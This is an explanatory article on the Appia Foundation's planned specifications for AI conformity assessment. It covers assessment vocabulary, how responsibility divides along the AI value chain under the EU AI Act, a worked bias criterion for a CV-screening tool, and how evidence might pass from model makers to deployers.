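# The Appia Foundation: the Linux Foundation's project for specifications to assess AI systems

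## What is the Appia Foundation, and what is conformity assessment?

The Appia Foundation is a collaboration of companies that plan to write free, public specifications for checking AI systems. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Appia's formation in San Francisco on 17 June 2026. International standards, laws and contracts already set requirements for AI, but the founders think there is no consistent way to show that a particular system meets them. Appia's members intend to restate those requirements in the specifications as criteria precise enough for an assessor to decide whether a system meets each one.

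Thirteen companies joined the Appia Foundation at the start. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm supply models, platforms or computing technology. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in fields such as mobile networks, payments and factory automation. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells tools for AI governance, and Armilla AI works in insurance for AI systems. The foundation also plans to form an advisory board with people from universities, government and civil society.

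The foundation's executive director is Craig Shank, who earlier chaired the Certification Working Group (2024), a group of researchers, auditors and company staff that reported on the certification of AI. At the launch, Shank said that AI systems now make decisions about loans, schools and jobs, and argued that the people affected deserve criteria that "hold up to scrutiny".

The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit organisation that hosts shared technology projects, including the Linux operating system and PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. It also takes on standards and specifications because it can offer competing companies a venue that no single one of them controls, as the news site Techstrong.ai explains in *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework*. Its Joint Development Foundation (JDF), which hosts Appia, gives such projects a legal structure.

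At launch, Appia had members and a plan, but its specifications were still in draft. Nemko Digital (2026), the AI arm of Nemko, listed the next steps on the day of the announcement: a full white paper and detailed specifications in August 2026, a webinar in September, and a conference or roundtable in October and November. Some early coverage overstated Appia's progress. Two days after the launch, Cooter (2026) wrote in *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving* that the Foundation "has established a set of criteria", when it had only announced that it would write them.

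### From a standard to a certificate

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Its common vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Specialists usually cite it as ISO/IEC 17000. The standard defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and adds that the process can also show that they are not fulfilled.

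The process usually begins with a standard. For an electric kettle, this is IEC 60335-1, which IEC (2020) issued for the safety of household appliances. It applies to single-phase appliances rated at up to 250 volts and covers the hazards that people can reasonably be expected to encounter. Its requirements come with tests, such as measuring how hot a handle becomes or how much current leaks. The standard generally does not take into account people, including children, whose physical, sensory or mental capabilities prevent them from using the appliance safely without help, and a certificate based on it has the same limit.

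Next, a laboratory tests the kettle. According to *Testing laboratories*, a page from IECEE, the IEC's system for certifying electrical equipment, the main check is the "type test". The laboratory puts representative samples of the kettle through a comprehensive set of tests, which usually destroys them. The manufacturer runs a more limited, non-destructive "routine test" on every kettle it makes, to catch unacceptable variations in production. Inspectors can later check kettles taken at random from the market.

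Before the kettle can be certified, a certification body has to review whether the laboratory's testing was suitable and adequate, and then decide whether the results show that the kettle meets the standard. If they do, it issues a statement that the kettle conforms, which is called attestation. ISO/IEC treat review, decision and attestation as distinct steps, with good reason, since a laboratory can measure accurately and still have tested the wrong samples.

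A buyer who has never heard of the certification body has no obvious reason to trust it, so an accreditation body checks the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency. Accreditation bodies often get their authority from government, but under ISO/IEC 17000 it can also come from contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a scheme. They must themselves meet another standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

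ISO writes standards but takes no part in these later steps. Its *Conformity assessment* page directs anyone who wants a certificate to an outside certification body.

### Who does the checking

Specialists sort assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing under assessment. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC 17000.

A first-party assessment is one that the provider of the product carries out itself. If a kettle maker pays a consultant to do an internal audit and controls the consultant's work, the audit is still first-party. When the maker then states that its kettle conforms, the statement is a "declaration".

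In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in the product as a user. For example, a hotel chain might test kettles before ordering a thousand of them. Second parties also include consumer groups and regulators that enforce product law on the public's behalf. ISO/IEC have no special name for the resulting statement.

A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Certification is third-party attestation about a product, process, system, person or organisation. Accreditation is also third-party attestation, but about the assessor.

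An assessment scheme is a set of rules that sets out what assessors will examine, the requirements it must meet and the method they will use. Every scheme has an owner, who is responsible for developing and maintaining it but doesn't have to run it day to day. The owner can be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body.

These distinctions affect how much a customer could rely on a future claim of conformity with Appia's specifications. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a "trust layer" in which third parties check conformity. The Foundation writes more loosely in its FAQ that organisations will use the specifications to "demonstrate" that their systems meet their obligations. A company could do that through an accredited certifier, or by testing its own system and publishing a declaration. The two would give a customer very different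 grounds for confidence, and at launch the Foundation had not said which, if either, it would require.

### Where Appia places itself

Appia describes its work as a "connecting layer" between standards and assessment. Kettle testing doesn't require such a layer, because the kettle's standard, IEC 60335-1, contains both the requirements and the tests. Much of the published material on AI is more general. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out what an organisation's system for managing AI should look like, but a company can follow it without having an agreed test for a particular hiring tool. Statements of principle are more general still, and the Appia Foundation calls them "not directly assessable".

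The table compares the two cases. The right-hand column describes Appia's plan as it stood at launch.

| Task | Electric kettle | AI system, on Appia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Set the requirements | IEC, in its safety standard | ISO/IEC and other standards bodies, lawmakers, parties to contracts |
| Write criteria an assessor can check | IEC, in the same standard | Appia's members |
| Set the rules of the scheme | The owner of the certification scheme | Open; Appia might own schemes or leave them to others |
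| Test or audit | Laboratory | Depends on the scheme |
| Certify | Certification body | Depends on the scheme |
| Check the certifier | Accreditation body | Depends on the scheme |

*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, arranges the relevant standards in five levels. Level 5 contains the requirements that a product or organisation must meet. Level 4 contains detailed rules that assessors must follow for a particular kind of product or sector, and level 3 contains the general rules for assessors. Levels 1 and 2 concern accreditation. Appia plans one layer of specifications on what is required and another on how to evaluate it, which would put its work roughly at levels 5 and 4.

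The entry in the third row of the table is deliberately left open because the Foundation commits itself only to producing criteria from which others can build schemes. Its Steering Committee decides whether the Foundation will also develop or own schemes itself. Writing criteria influences what assessors look for, but owning a scheme would also let the Foundation decide who may assess, by what method and how often.

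Nemko Digital compares the missing layer to building codes and to the safety marks on electrical products, and writes that AI "has not had that layer. Until now." The comparison explains the aim well, but "Until now" was premature in June 2026, since nobody could yet test an AI system against a finished Appia specification. Nemko also sells assessment services and expects the specifications to strengthen that business.

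### What Appia says it will not do

The Foundation claims no regulatory authority and will not make law. It says its specifications are meant to make existing rules work in practice rather than add new ones. According to Nemko Digital, the relevant obligations can come from contracts, sector codes and supply chain expectations as well as from laws and regulations.

Appia's specifications will build on ISO/IEC standards and in places refer to them. Appia does not intend to replace those standards or compete with the bodies that write them. Its own documents will be free, but a company may still need access to an ISO/IEC standard, on the publisher's terms, to apply a specification in full.

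The Appia Foundation expects that some of its specifications may become foundational standards over time, if a recognised body adopts them through its normal procedures. The Linux Foundation's OpenChain Project, which deals with open source software in supply chains, already maintains a specification that is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 5230:2020.

The Foundation will not confer compliance with the law either. It answers this question in its FAQ with "No", because it distinguishes between two words that many people treat as synonyms.

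### Conformity and compliance

Appia uses "conformity" to mean a technical finding that something meets specified criteria. Compliance is the legal status of an organisation that has met a binding obligation. An assessor can establish conformity, but compliance depends on the law that imposes the obligation and on the authorities and courts that apply it.

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and an assessor finds that the tool conforms to an Appia criterion on managing risk. The company may still be breaking the law, perhaps because the law requires something the criterion does not cover, or because the company uses the tool in a way the assessor never examined. A company may also meet its legal duties without using an Appia specification.

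Appia did not take this distinction from the standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, which does not define "conformity" and states in a note that it does not address the concept of compliance. The US standards agency NIST reproduces the note in its own glossary. People in the field also use the terms loosely. For example, *What is conformity assessment?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum, a body for accreditation organisations, refers to "demonstrating compliance with standards" where Appia would write "conformity". Readers of certificates and marketing material should therefore check which of the two a company is claiming, whatever word it uses.

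ISO/IEC agree with Appia on the substance, though. They describe a statement of conformity as an assurance that does not, of itself, provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". Appia cannot give its own specifications legal effect, which has to come from elsewhere. A contract can require a certificate, and a legislature can decide that products meeting a certain standard are presumed to comply with the law, as the EU does with the harmonised standards that support its AI Act.

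### Why AI is harder to fit into the sequence

A kettle may contain parts from several suppliers, but it reaches the testing laboratory as a finished product with one manufacturer answerable for it. Responsibility for an AI system is often divided. One company trains a language model, a second adapts it, a third builds it into business software, and a fourth configures and deploys it. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022), an early study of the problem for the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes seven different arrangements. The first draft of the AI Act had assumed that a single entity places a given system on the market. An assessor has to know which part is under examination and who controls it. The company at the end of the chain may have no access to the model's training data or internal test results, so Appia wants companies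 earlier in the chain to pass on evidence with the product.

A type test works for kettles because the kettles made later will be nearly identical to the samples tested. The maker of an AI model can replace it with a new version after the sale, sometimes without any action by the customer, and the customer can change the system by connecting it to new data or tools. A certificate for the earlier version may then describe something that is no longer in use. Conformity assessment can deal with change through repeated checks that keep a statement of conformity valid, which ISO/IEC call "surveillance". The body that issued the statement can also suspend or withdraw it. But there is no agreed rule for how large a change to an AI system must be before someone has to check it again.

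The behaviour of an AI system also depends heavily on how people use it. A laboratory can try most of what an owner is likely to do with a kettle, but it cannot try every request to a general-purpose language model, which may draft a letter for one customer and sort job applications for another. Regulators have faced a similar problem with medical software. CEN and CENELEC say that under Europe's earlier rules for medical devices, product checks gave too little assurance for software, "because it is impossible to test software exhaustively". Assessors therefore also examined how the manufacturer developed the software and monitored the product after sale. For advanced AI models, OpenAI argues that evaluators increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, and how they tried to draw out its abilities. Without those details, a customer who gives the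 same model different tools cannot tell whether the result still applies.

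## What will the Appia specifications contain?

The Appia Foundation's planned specifications have two layers. Requirements and Guidance will state what an organisation has to show about an AI system, and Assessment Enablement will state how an assessor evaluates it. In a safety standard for kettles, a limit on leakage current would belong to the first layer, and the instructions for measuring it would belong to the second. The Linux Foundation says the documents will also contain "component typologies", or classifications of the parts of an AI system. An assessor could use them for a process as well as for a model or an application.

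According to Nemko Digital, the specifications have to answer three questions: what the assessor is examining, who is responsible for what, and what counts as good, in terms specific enough to test. The order makes sense because a test result is of little use until everyone agrees on what the assessor tested and who can fix it.

The Foundation pointed readers to a white paper for more detail. Nemko Digital reports that the paper groups the founding members by their role in the value chain and places Nemko with the organisations that assess and certify AI systems. The press release and FAQ explain the structure but contain no sample criterion, so an invented case is the easiest way to see what the members would have to write.

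### Naming the parts of a CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. A model maker has trained a general-purpose language model. Another company, the fine-tuner, has trained that model further on old job descriptions and CVs to score how well each CV fits a job. A software vendor builds the adapted model into a product that reads CVs, stores them in a database and shows recruiters a ranked list. The employer writes the job description, sets the score an applicant needs to go forward, and decides whether a recruiter will look at applicants who score below it.

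Real recruitment can work much like this. *Introduction and background*, from the AI fairness research project AEQUITAS, describes a recruitment firm whose tool ranks candidates by how closely they match the job profile. Recruiters then review, interview and shortlist them before presenting a final selection to the client. Bias can enter at several points in this process.

If the employer tells applicants that an assessor has checked its AI, the claim could refer to the language model, the adapted model, the vendor's product or the employer's own set-up. Appia's typology is supposed to remove that ambiguity by giving everyone the same names for the possible objects of conformity. Nemko Digital's example separates the language model, its adaptation, the business system built around it and the settings chosen for its use. The table applies that division to the CV tool, using illustrative details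 that do not come from an Appia specification.

| Object of conformity | What it includes | Who answers for it | What that party may be unable to see or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The trained model and its built-in safeguards | Model maker | The jobs that customers will give the model |
| Fine-tuned model | The adapted model, and the CVs and scores used to adapt it | Fine-tuner | The original training data; the employer's cut-off score |
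| Screening product | The CV reader, the instructions to the model, the database and the ranked list | Vendor | The data behind the model; the employer's settings |
| Configured service | The job description, the cut-off score and the rules for human review | Employer | The inner workings of the product and the model |

The name of an object would also need to include a version, since the fine-tuner might retrain its model every month. The configured service's name would need to include its settings on the day of the test. OpenAI's list of what evaluators should disclose could supply some of these fields. The list includes the system, its tools, and the checks that evaluators ran to validate their own results.

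Some objects of assessment will be processes. For example, an assessor could audit the vendor's procedure for handling complaints from rejected applicants without running the model, but the audit would not measure how well the model scores CVs.

Other organisations already divide these roles differently. Five days after Appia's launch, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which gives auditors procedures for one role. The guidelines define a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes "foundational or fine-tuned" models. The model maker and the fine-tuner in the CV example would therefore both be model providers, whereas Nemko Digital's list puts their work in separate categories. An employer with one report based on each scheme would have to work out for itself whether the two reports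 covered the same work.

### Who answers for each part

Nemko Digital writes that under Appia's plan, each party will demonstrate conformity for the parts it actually controls, "not more, not less". The employer would not have to document how the model maker trained the language model and could rely on the model maker's evidence for that part, but it would still have to answer for its own cut-off score.

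Lawmakers have found the division harder to make. Engler and Renda tried in 2022 to work out who would carry the main duties under the AI Act as the European Commission had proposed it the year before. The proposal put most of them on the "provider", in effect the last company to develop a system or integrate it into a product before someone sold or used it. Engler and Renda applied that definition to seven arrangements, which they also put to two expert workshops:

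- A company builds a system for its own use, such as a warehouse operator that allocates tasks to its staff.
- A contractor builds a system for one client, such as fraud detection for a bank.
- A company sells access to a finished system through an application or programming interface, and customers cannot change the model.
- A vendor sells software that trains a model on the customer's own data. Some US colleges set their tuition prices with software of this kind.
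- A vendor sells a product that goes on learning from its users' data, as Amazon's Alexa does with voices.
- One company trains a system and another fine-tunes it.
- A company combines several AI systems in one product, such as software that monitors students during exams.

The answer was clear for the warehouse operator, which was both provider and user. In the contractor's case, the bank became the provider of a system that it had not built and might not fully understand. Engler and Renda warned that this could encourage companies to sell development as a service to avoid the Act's requirements. With the college software, the vendor had the code and the college had the data, so neither could fully assess the system without the other.

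The proposal counted certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk. For the CV tool, the maker of a general model that was not high-risk would have had no high-risk duties. The fine-tuner would have taken them on by adapting the model for recruitment. If the vendor's integration then counted as a "substantial modification", the duties for the finished product would have moved to the vendor. The original provider could have some influence on this by setting out in its own conformity assessment which changes were substantial.

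This analysis is partly out of date because it covers a proposal that legislators amended before adopting the Act in 2024. Engler and Renda also acknowledged that they left out companies that only collect data and that OpenAI's fine-tuning API did not fit neatly into any one category.

The underlying problem remained in the final Act, though. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, examines how the Act divides duties among foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, the same four roles as in the CV example. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, explains that a company that modifies an AI system may become its new provider if the result is high-risk. The original provider may then have to help that company comply, even if its own work is outside high-risk areas.

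Control and legal duty can therefore fall on different companies. An Appia specification could require an assessor to get evidence about the fine-tuned model from the fine-tuner, but it could not determine who a regulator will hold responsible for the finished tool. The members will also need a rule, missing from the FAQ, for when a modified model becomes a new object of conformity.

### From legal duties to checks

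Once the parties have named an object and agreed who is responsible for it, someone has to write the criteria. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden, have already tried this for the AI Act's high-risk systems in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They first sorted the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven of these, including human oversight, transparency and fairness, came from the ethics guidelines of an earlier European expert group. They added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which the guidelines covered only in part.

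They then split the headings into 48 narrower requirements and looked for accepted ways to check each one. Their sources included ISO/IEC standards, an auditors' manual, the EU's data protection law and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Where these did not describe a technical procedure in enough detail, the researchers used the scientific literature. They ended up with 66 verification activities.

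Each activity has two labels, a type and a target. The type is either a "control", such as a policy, a record or an organisational safeguard, or a "test", which measures how the system behaves. The target is the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product, and some activities have more than one target. Appia's typology would need to be finer than this for the CV tool, because the label "model" covers both the model maker's work and the fine-tuner's.

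The published tables contain 53 controls and only 13 tests, and some of the tests mainly check whether somebody else has done the testing. For example, the assessor is to determine whether the company has tried "chaos engineering", which means deliberately causing faults to see whether a system recovers. An organisation with good records could do well on most of the list without anyone measuring how its system performs.

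That balance partly reflects the Act, which imposes many documentation and management duties. It would not satisfy every Appia member. Writing for the insurer Armilla AI in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, Dawson (2026) argues that governance policies alone do not show how a model performs or fails, and that benchmarks rarely capture how a system behaves in operation.

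Buscemi and colleagues tried the list on a system from the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that uses AI to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside connected vehicles. Some entries describe completed work, such as testing the system against synthetic attacks. Others are still instructions, such as making sure that the system falls back on simpler rules if the AI fails. The entry on performance evidence calls for a detection rate but does not report one. The case shows that engineers can organise their evidence under these headings, but not whether two assessors would reach the same verdict about the system. Appia's specifications would have to make such agreement likely.

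### A criterion for bias

Even after this translation, the assessor may not have a clear question to answer. Under fairness, Buscemi and colleagues list the activity "Verify that fairness metrics are applied across protected groups." Protected groups are those the law shields from discrimination, such as groups defined by sex or ethnicity. The vendor of the CV tool could calculate such a metric, get a terrible result and still pass, because none of the 66 activities sets a numerical pass mark.

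A stricter version might require the tool to select applicants from every listed group at a rate at least 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines. Choosing this or any other threshold is a policy decision that can't be settled with statistics.

Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply. The tool selects 60 from group A (30%) and 42 from group B (21%). Dividing 21 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.70, so the tool fails.

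But 400 applications are a small sample, and another 400 would give a somewhat different ratio. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The usual method uses the logarithm of the ratio, here −0.357, which has a standard error of √(0.70/60 + 0.79/42), or about 0.175. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an interval from about 0.50 to 0.99. The data are compatible with a tool that selects group B half as often as group A, or almost as often.

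The criterion did not include a decision rule, so the verdict depends on which one the assessor uses. The tool fails if the assessor looks only at the measured ratio. A lenient rule might fail a tool only when the whole interval is below 0.8, and this tool would not fail because its interval reaches 0.99. Under a cautious rule, which might require the whole interval to be at or above 0.8, the tool would not pass. Two competent assessors could therefore follow the criterion as written and report opposite results from the same 400 applications.

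An assessor who looked only at the measured ratio would also fail some even-handed tools by chance. With samples of this size, a tool that selects 30% of both groups in the long run would fail about one time in seven. More data would help. If the rates stayed at 30% and 21%, the assessor would need about 1,300 applicants from each group before the whole interval fell below 0.8.

A fuller criterion could read as follows:

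> *This is an illustration, not an Appia text.* At the employer's chosen cut-off score, the tool must select applicants from each listed group at a rate at least 0.8 times that of the group it selects most often. To check this, the assessor uses at least 1,300 applications from each group and calculates the ratio with its 95% confidence interval. The tool passes if the whole interval is at or above 0.8 and fails if the whole interval is below 0.8. Otherwise, the result is undecided and the assessor collects more data. The employer arranges a new test after any change to the model, the product or the cut-off score.

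The requirement would fit in Appia's Requirements and Guidance layer, and the evaluation part in Assessment Enablement. The evaluation part is longer, and changing it can reverse a result even when the requirement stays the same, so both layers of a finished Appia specification deserve equal attention.

Many employers will never receive 2,600 applications for one kind of job. An employer could pool several vacancies, but their cut-off scores may differ. The vendor could pool data from all its customers, but the result would describe the product in average use, not this employer's service. The members would have to choose between a test that only large employers can complete and one that is often inconclusive.

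The assessor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and an employer may not have that information or may hesitate to use it. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that a new EU regulation will permit processing personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A specification for use in several countries could not assume that the same data will be available in all of them.

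Finally, selection rates don't account for qualifications. If more people in group A had the licence the job requires, a fair tool could produce unequal rates. The members could instead compare only applicants whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified, but any bias in the recruiters' judgement would then affect the test.

### Whose criterion is it?

The illustrative criterion applies to the configured service, which the employer is responsible for, and not to the fine-tuned model. The model produces the scores, but the ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off.

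The employer can change the ratio by moving the cut-off, without any change by the fine-tuner. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the present cut-off passes 30% of group A and 21% of group B. If the employer lowered the cut-off until 60% of group A passed, about 49% of group B would pass and the ratio would rise to 0.81, above the threshold. If the employer raised it until only 10% of group A passed, about 6% of group B would pass and the ratio would fall to 0.59.

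A certificate for the fine-tuned model could not guarantee any particular ratio. It could report a figure that the fine-tuner controls, such as the gap between the two groups' average scores, which is about 0.28 of a standard deviation in this example. The employer would then need a separate check at its own cut-off. Assessing bias in the CV tool would therefore require at least two criteria, each applying to a different object and with a different party responsible for meeting it.

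### Choosing the modules

Appia's specifications will be modular, so an organisation uses only the parts that concern it. The Linux Foundation says which parts those are will depend on the organisation's role, the component and the regulatory context. The employer in the example might combine a module for organisations that deploy AI with one for recruitment and another for the country where it is hiring. The model maker would use modules about the language model but not the one on recruitment.

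The Scania case shows why the sector matters. Buscemi and colleagues' activity on bias in data involves checking for "representation gaps". For the CV tool, that would mean checking whether the training data include enough people from each group. Scania's system did not assess applicants, so its engineers balanced the kinds of cyberattack in their data. Both interpretations are reasonable, but they require different data and expertise, and a single test would suit neither company. Dawson likewise doubts that any one certification or assessment scheme could cover everything important about an AI system, because sectors, uses and risks differ.

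The arrangement should also keep assessment costs proportionate. Nemko Digital says, for example, that a company configuring a recruitment tool will not have to assess the entire value chain from scratch. This could determine whether a small employer can afford an assessment.

But a company that selects its own modules can leave out an awkward one. The vendor might get its CV reader and database assessed, skip the module on ranking, and advertise that its product conforms. The Appia Foundation says that an organisation "composes the specifications relevant to its position", but the FAQ does not identify who checks the selection. An assessment scheme could require the company to list every module it left out and explain why. The assessor would review the list, and the buyer would need to see it too.

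There can also be gaps between modules. The fine-tuner might test its model only on plain-text CVs, while the vendor's CV reader scrambles the dates in two-column documents. Each company could meet the criteria for its own part while the finished tool misjudged applicants who used that layout. To catch this, Appia would need criteria for the points where the parts meet, or at least one test of the assembled system. Someone would have to be responsible for that test, most obviously the vendor, because it joins the parts.

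### What had appeared by December 2026

Nemko Digital's launch-day timetable scheduled the full white paper and detailed specifications for August 2026. Searches up to early December found neither, nor any record of the webinar planned for September. The searches may have missed something, since the Foundation could have circulated drafts among its members, who write the specifications, or published something without much publicity. It is also unclear whether the newsletter planned for September and the event planned for October and November went ahead.

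The status of the white paper is unclear. At launch, the Foundation's home page and the press release both directed readers to one. On the same day, Nemko Digital published a post inviting readers to read the "full" paper, but also listing the full paper's release for August. The August document may have been meant as a longer edition, but the post does not explain the difference.

Dawson's post of 21 July 2026 is the latest dated statement found from a founding member. It describes the two layers and their purposes but mentions no published specification. The post predates the August date, so it cannot show whether the Foundation kept to its timetable.

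A delay of a few months might not matter much to European employers. According to Simmons & Simmons, the AI Act's rules for the category of high-risk systems that includes recruitment tools will apply from 2 December 2027. Assessors would still need time before then to learn the criteria and try them on real products. In the meantime, a vendor that advertises conformity with Appia should be able to tell its customers which document and version it means.

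## How would evidence pass from a model's maker to the companies that use the model?

Appia uses the term "evidence pass-through" for letting a company rely on assessments that its suppliers have already passed. For example, a retailer that buys an AI assistant would use the model maker's evidence about the model and assess only its own use of the model. The Linux Foundation expects this to reduce friction "while maintaining clear boundaries of accountability". Appia has published only a few sentences on how this will work, and they leave out some steps the process would almost certainly need.

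### From the model maker to the retailer

Suppose a model maker sells access to a language model. A software company, the integrator, builds the model into a customer-service assistant. A retailer, the deployer, puts the assistant on its website. The table lists the steps by which evidence about the model could reach the retailer, and how much of each step Appia has described.

| Step | What Appia has published |
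|---|---|
| An assessor checks the model against the criteria for model makers | The step itself, but not who may act as assessor |
| The assessor records the result for a named version of the model, with the conditions of the test | A plan for shared names for the parts of a system, but nothing on versions or conditions |
| The integrator and the retailer each check that their use falls within those conditions | Nothing; this step is an inference |
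| The integrator and the retailer each assess what they have added | The step itself |

The Appia Foundation writes in its FAQ that each party "remains accountable for its own role and use". That implies some check of whether the supplier's evidence fits that role and use, but the FAQ does not describe one or mention expiry dates for the evidence.

The gap matters because a test result holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose the assessor tested version 4.1 of the model in English conversations, with the maker's safety settings on and no access to other software. If the retailer wants to serve customers in Polish, it can't rely on that result. It can ask the model maker for a Polish test, pay for one itself or keep the assistant to English. But it will discover the mismatch only if the test conditions come with the result and someone compares them with the retailer's plans.

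OpenAI's list of what evaluators should disclose would cover much of this information. Other industries already have a format for passing on such information. The *Conformity Credential* specification from UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade facilitation, requires a digital certificate to identify the standard, give measurable thresholds where appropriate, and state unambiguously whether the product conforms. It also recommends including the measured values.

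Those values could matter to the retailer as much as whether the model passes. Suppose a criterion requires the model to refuse at least 95% of requests for other customers' data. A model that refuses 95.2% and one that refuses 99.9% would both pass, but the first would fail to refuse 48 times as often.

### Counting the checks

A hypothetical example illustrates how much work reusing evidence could save. One model maker supplies 5 integrators, and each integrator supplies 40 retailers, for a total of 200 retailers. There are 30 criteria for the model, 20 for each integration and 15 for each deployment.

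If every retailer checks everything, each makes 65 checks, for a total of 13,000. Reuse reduces the total to 3,130, because an assessor checks the model once, each integrator's product goes through its 20 checks once, and each retailer makes only the 15 checks on its own deployment.

That total is right only if the suppliers' evidence always covers each company's use. If each of the 205 companies downstream of the model maker makes 5 checks to confirm this, the total rises by 1,025 to 4,155, which is 68% fewer than 13,000.

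| Arrangement | Model | Integration | Deployment | Fit of evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every retailer checks everything | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Reuse, with no checks of fit | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,130 |
| Reuse, with 5 checks of fit per company | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,025 | 4,155 |

Most of the remaining work is the retailers' own 3,000 checks, which reuse cannot remove. The checks of fit could be more thorough, since each retailer could make 48 of them before the total came close to 13,000 again.

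The 68% is not a forecast, though. Few retailers have the access to check the model criteria themselves, so for many of them pass-through would provide evidence they would otherwise lack but save little work. The count also gives every check equal weight, although testing a model might take weeks and comparing two version numbers takes a minute. Nobody can measure the saving until Appia publishes its specifications.

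When the model maker releases a new version, the assessor repeats the 30 model checks and all 205 downstream companies repeat their checks of fit, for a total of 1,055 checks. The downstream companies do 1,025 of these, even though they did not ask for the new version. Twelve updates a year would require 12,660 checks, even if no integrator or retailer changed anything of its own. Without reuse, each update would require 6,000 model checks instead of 30.

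Reuse also lets one mistake affect many companies. If the assessor wrongly passes the model on one criterion, the error affects all 200 retailers, whereas an error about one integrator's product affects 40.

Reuse makes the retailers' errors coincide without making them more common on average. Suppose each check of a model criterion has a 1% chance of giving the wrong result, independently of the others. Anyone who makes all 30 checks then has about a 26% chance of at least one error. If the 200 retailers each checked the model themselves, about 52 of them would get something wrong, and their disagreement with the others might expose the errors. If they all reuse one set of results, there is about a 26% chance that all 200 receive the same errors and a 74% chance that none receives any.

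A second assessor could repeat the 30 model checks, which would raise the total number of checks only from 4,155 to 4,185. If the two assessors made independent errors and settled every disagreement correctly, the chance of an error remaining would fall from 26% to about 0.3%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two assessors who use the same flawed test will tend to make the same mistake. It would still be sensible to use some of the saved effort to recheck the results that most companies rely on.

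### How other industries reuse assessments

Electrical manufacturers have reused test results across borders for decades. Under the CB Scheme, which IECEE runs, a participating laboratory tests a kettle and a national certification body issues a test certificate with the report attached. The manufacturer can take these to certification bodies in other member countries, which use them instead of repeating the tests. Those bodies may ask for a sample to confirm that it matches the kettle that was tested. The test certificate alone does not entitle the manufacturer to use another country's safety mark.

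Member countries can also declare national differences from the IEC standard, for example because their mains supply is different. The laboratory then has to cover the differences for each country where the manufacturer wants approval. Appia could similarly publish a list of common ways that deployments differ from the conditions of a model test, such as another language or younger users. The retailer in the example would then know in advance that it needed a separate test in Polish.

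FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, divides the work in more detail. A software company that runs its product on an authorised cloud platform can "inherit" some of the platform's security controls, such as the guards and locks at the data centre. Other controls are shared. For example, the platform may offer encryption, but the software company has to switch it on and manage the keys. The platform provider supplies a table showing whether the provider, its customer or both are responsible for each control.

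Each federal agency still decides whether to use a service. A 2022 law directs agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but an agency can ask for more if it demonstrates a need. Appia cannot impose a similar presumption on its users, so a downstream company could reject a supplier's evidence unless a contract or a scheme's rules required the company to accept it.

Private companies often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls for security and related matters. A "Type 2" report covers how well the controls worked over a past period, often six to twelve months. The customer's own auditor can use the report as evidence about outsourced work, after checking that it covers the right service and dates.

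A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the supplier assumes its customers have, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. If the supplier depends on a cloud provider, the supplier's auditor can leave out the provider's controls, and the customer then needs separate evidence about them. A customer who reads only the auditor's opinion can miss both limits. An Appia certificate for a model would need a similar list of assumptions, such as that integrators will keep the maker's safety settings on.

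The American programme for certifying health software holds a developer responsible for its whole product, including parts supplied by other companies. A developer can meet a criterion with the help of another company's product, known as "relied upon software". According to ONC (2026), the federal health technology office, certification bodies must report this software for a public list, and the certificate remains valid only if the certified product is used with it. If the other company's software turns out not to conform, the developer's product is subject to corrective action. Appia has yet to decide what would happen to an integrator's certificate if the model's certificate proved to be wrong.

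Certificates can also pass along a supply chain in digital form. Pyx's *How DCC's Flow* describes a pilot in which three responsible-minerals schemes and a Canadian provincial ministry tried linking certificates from early in the supply chain to smelters and then to companies further downstream. The comparison with AI is limited because fine-tuning a model can change the behaviour that the assessor measured, whereas smelting copper does not change how the mine treated its workers.

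### When the evidence no longer applies

A company that fine-tunes a model changes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The original results on accuracy or refusals may then no longer hold, even if the company only wanted the model to sound friendlier. Evidence about how the maker collected its training data would still be valid. An Appia specification could therefore list which model criteria need a new test after fine-tuning. The cautious choice would be to treat every result about behaviour as void until someone has repeated the test on the new weights.

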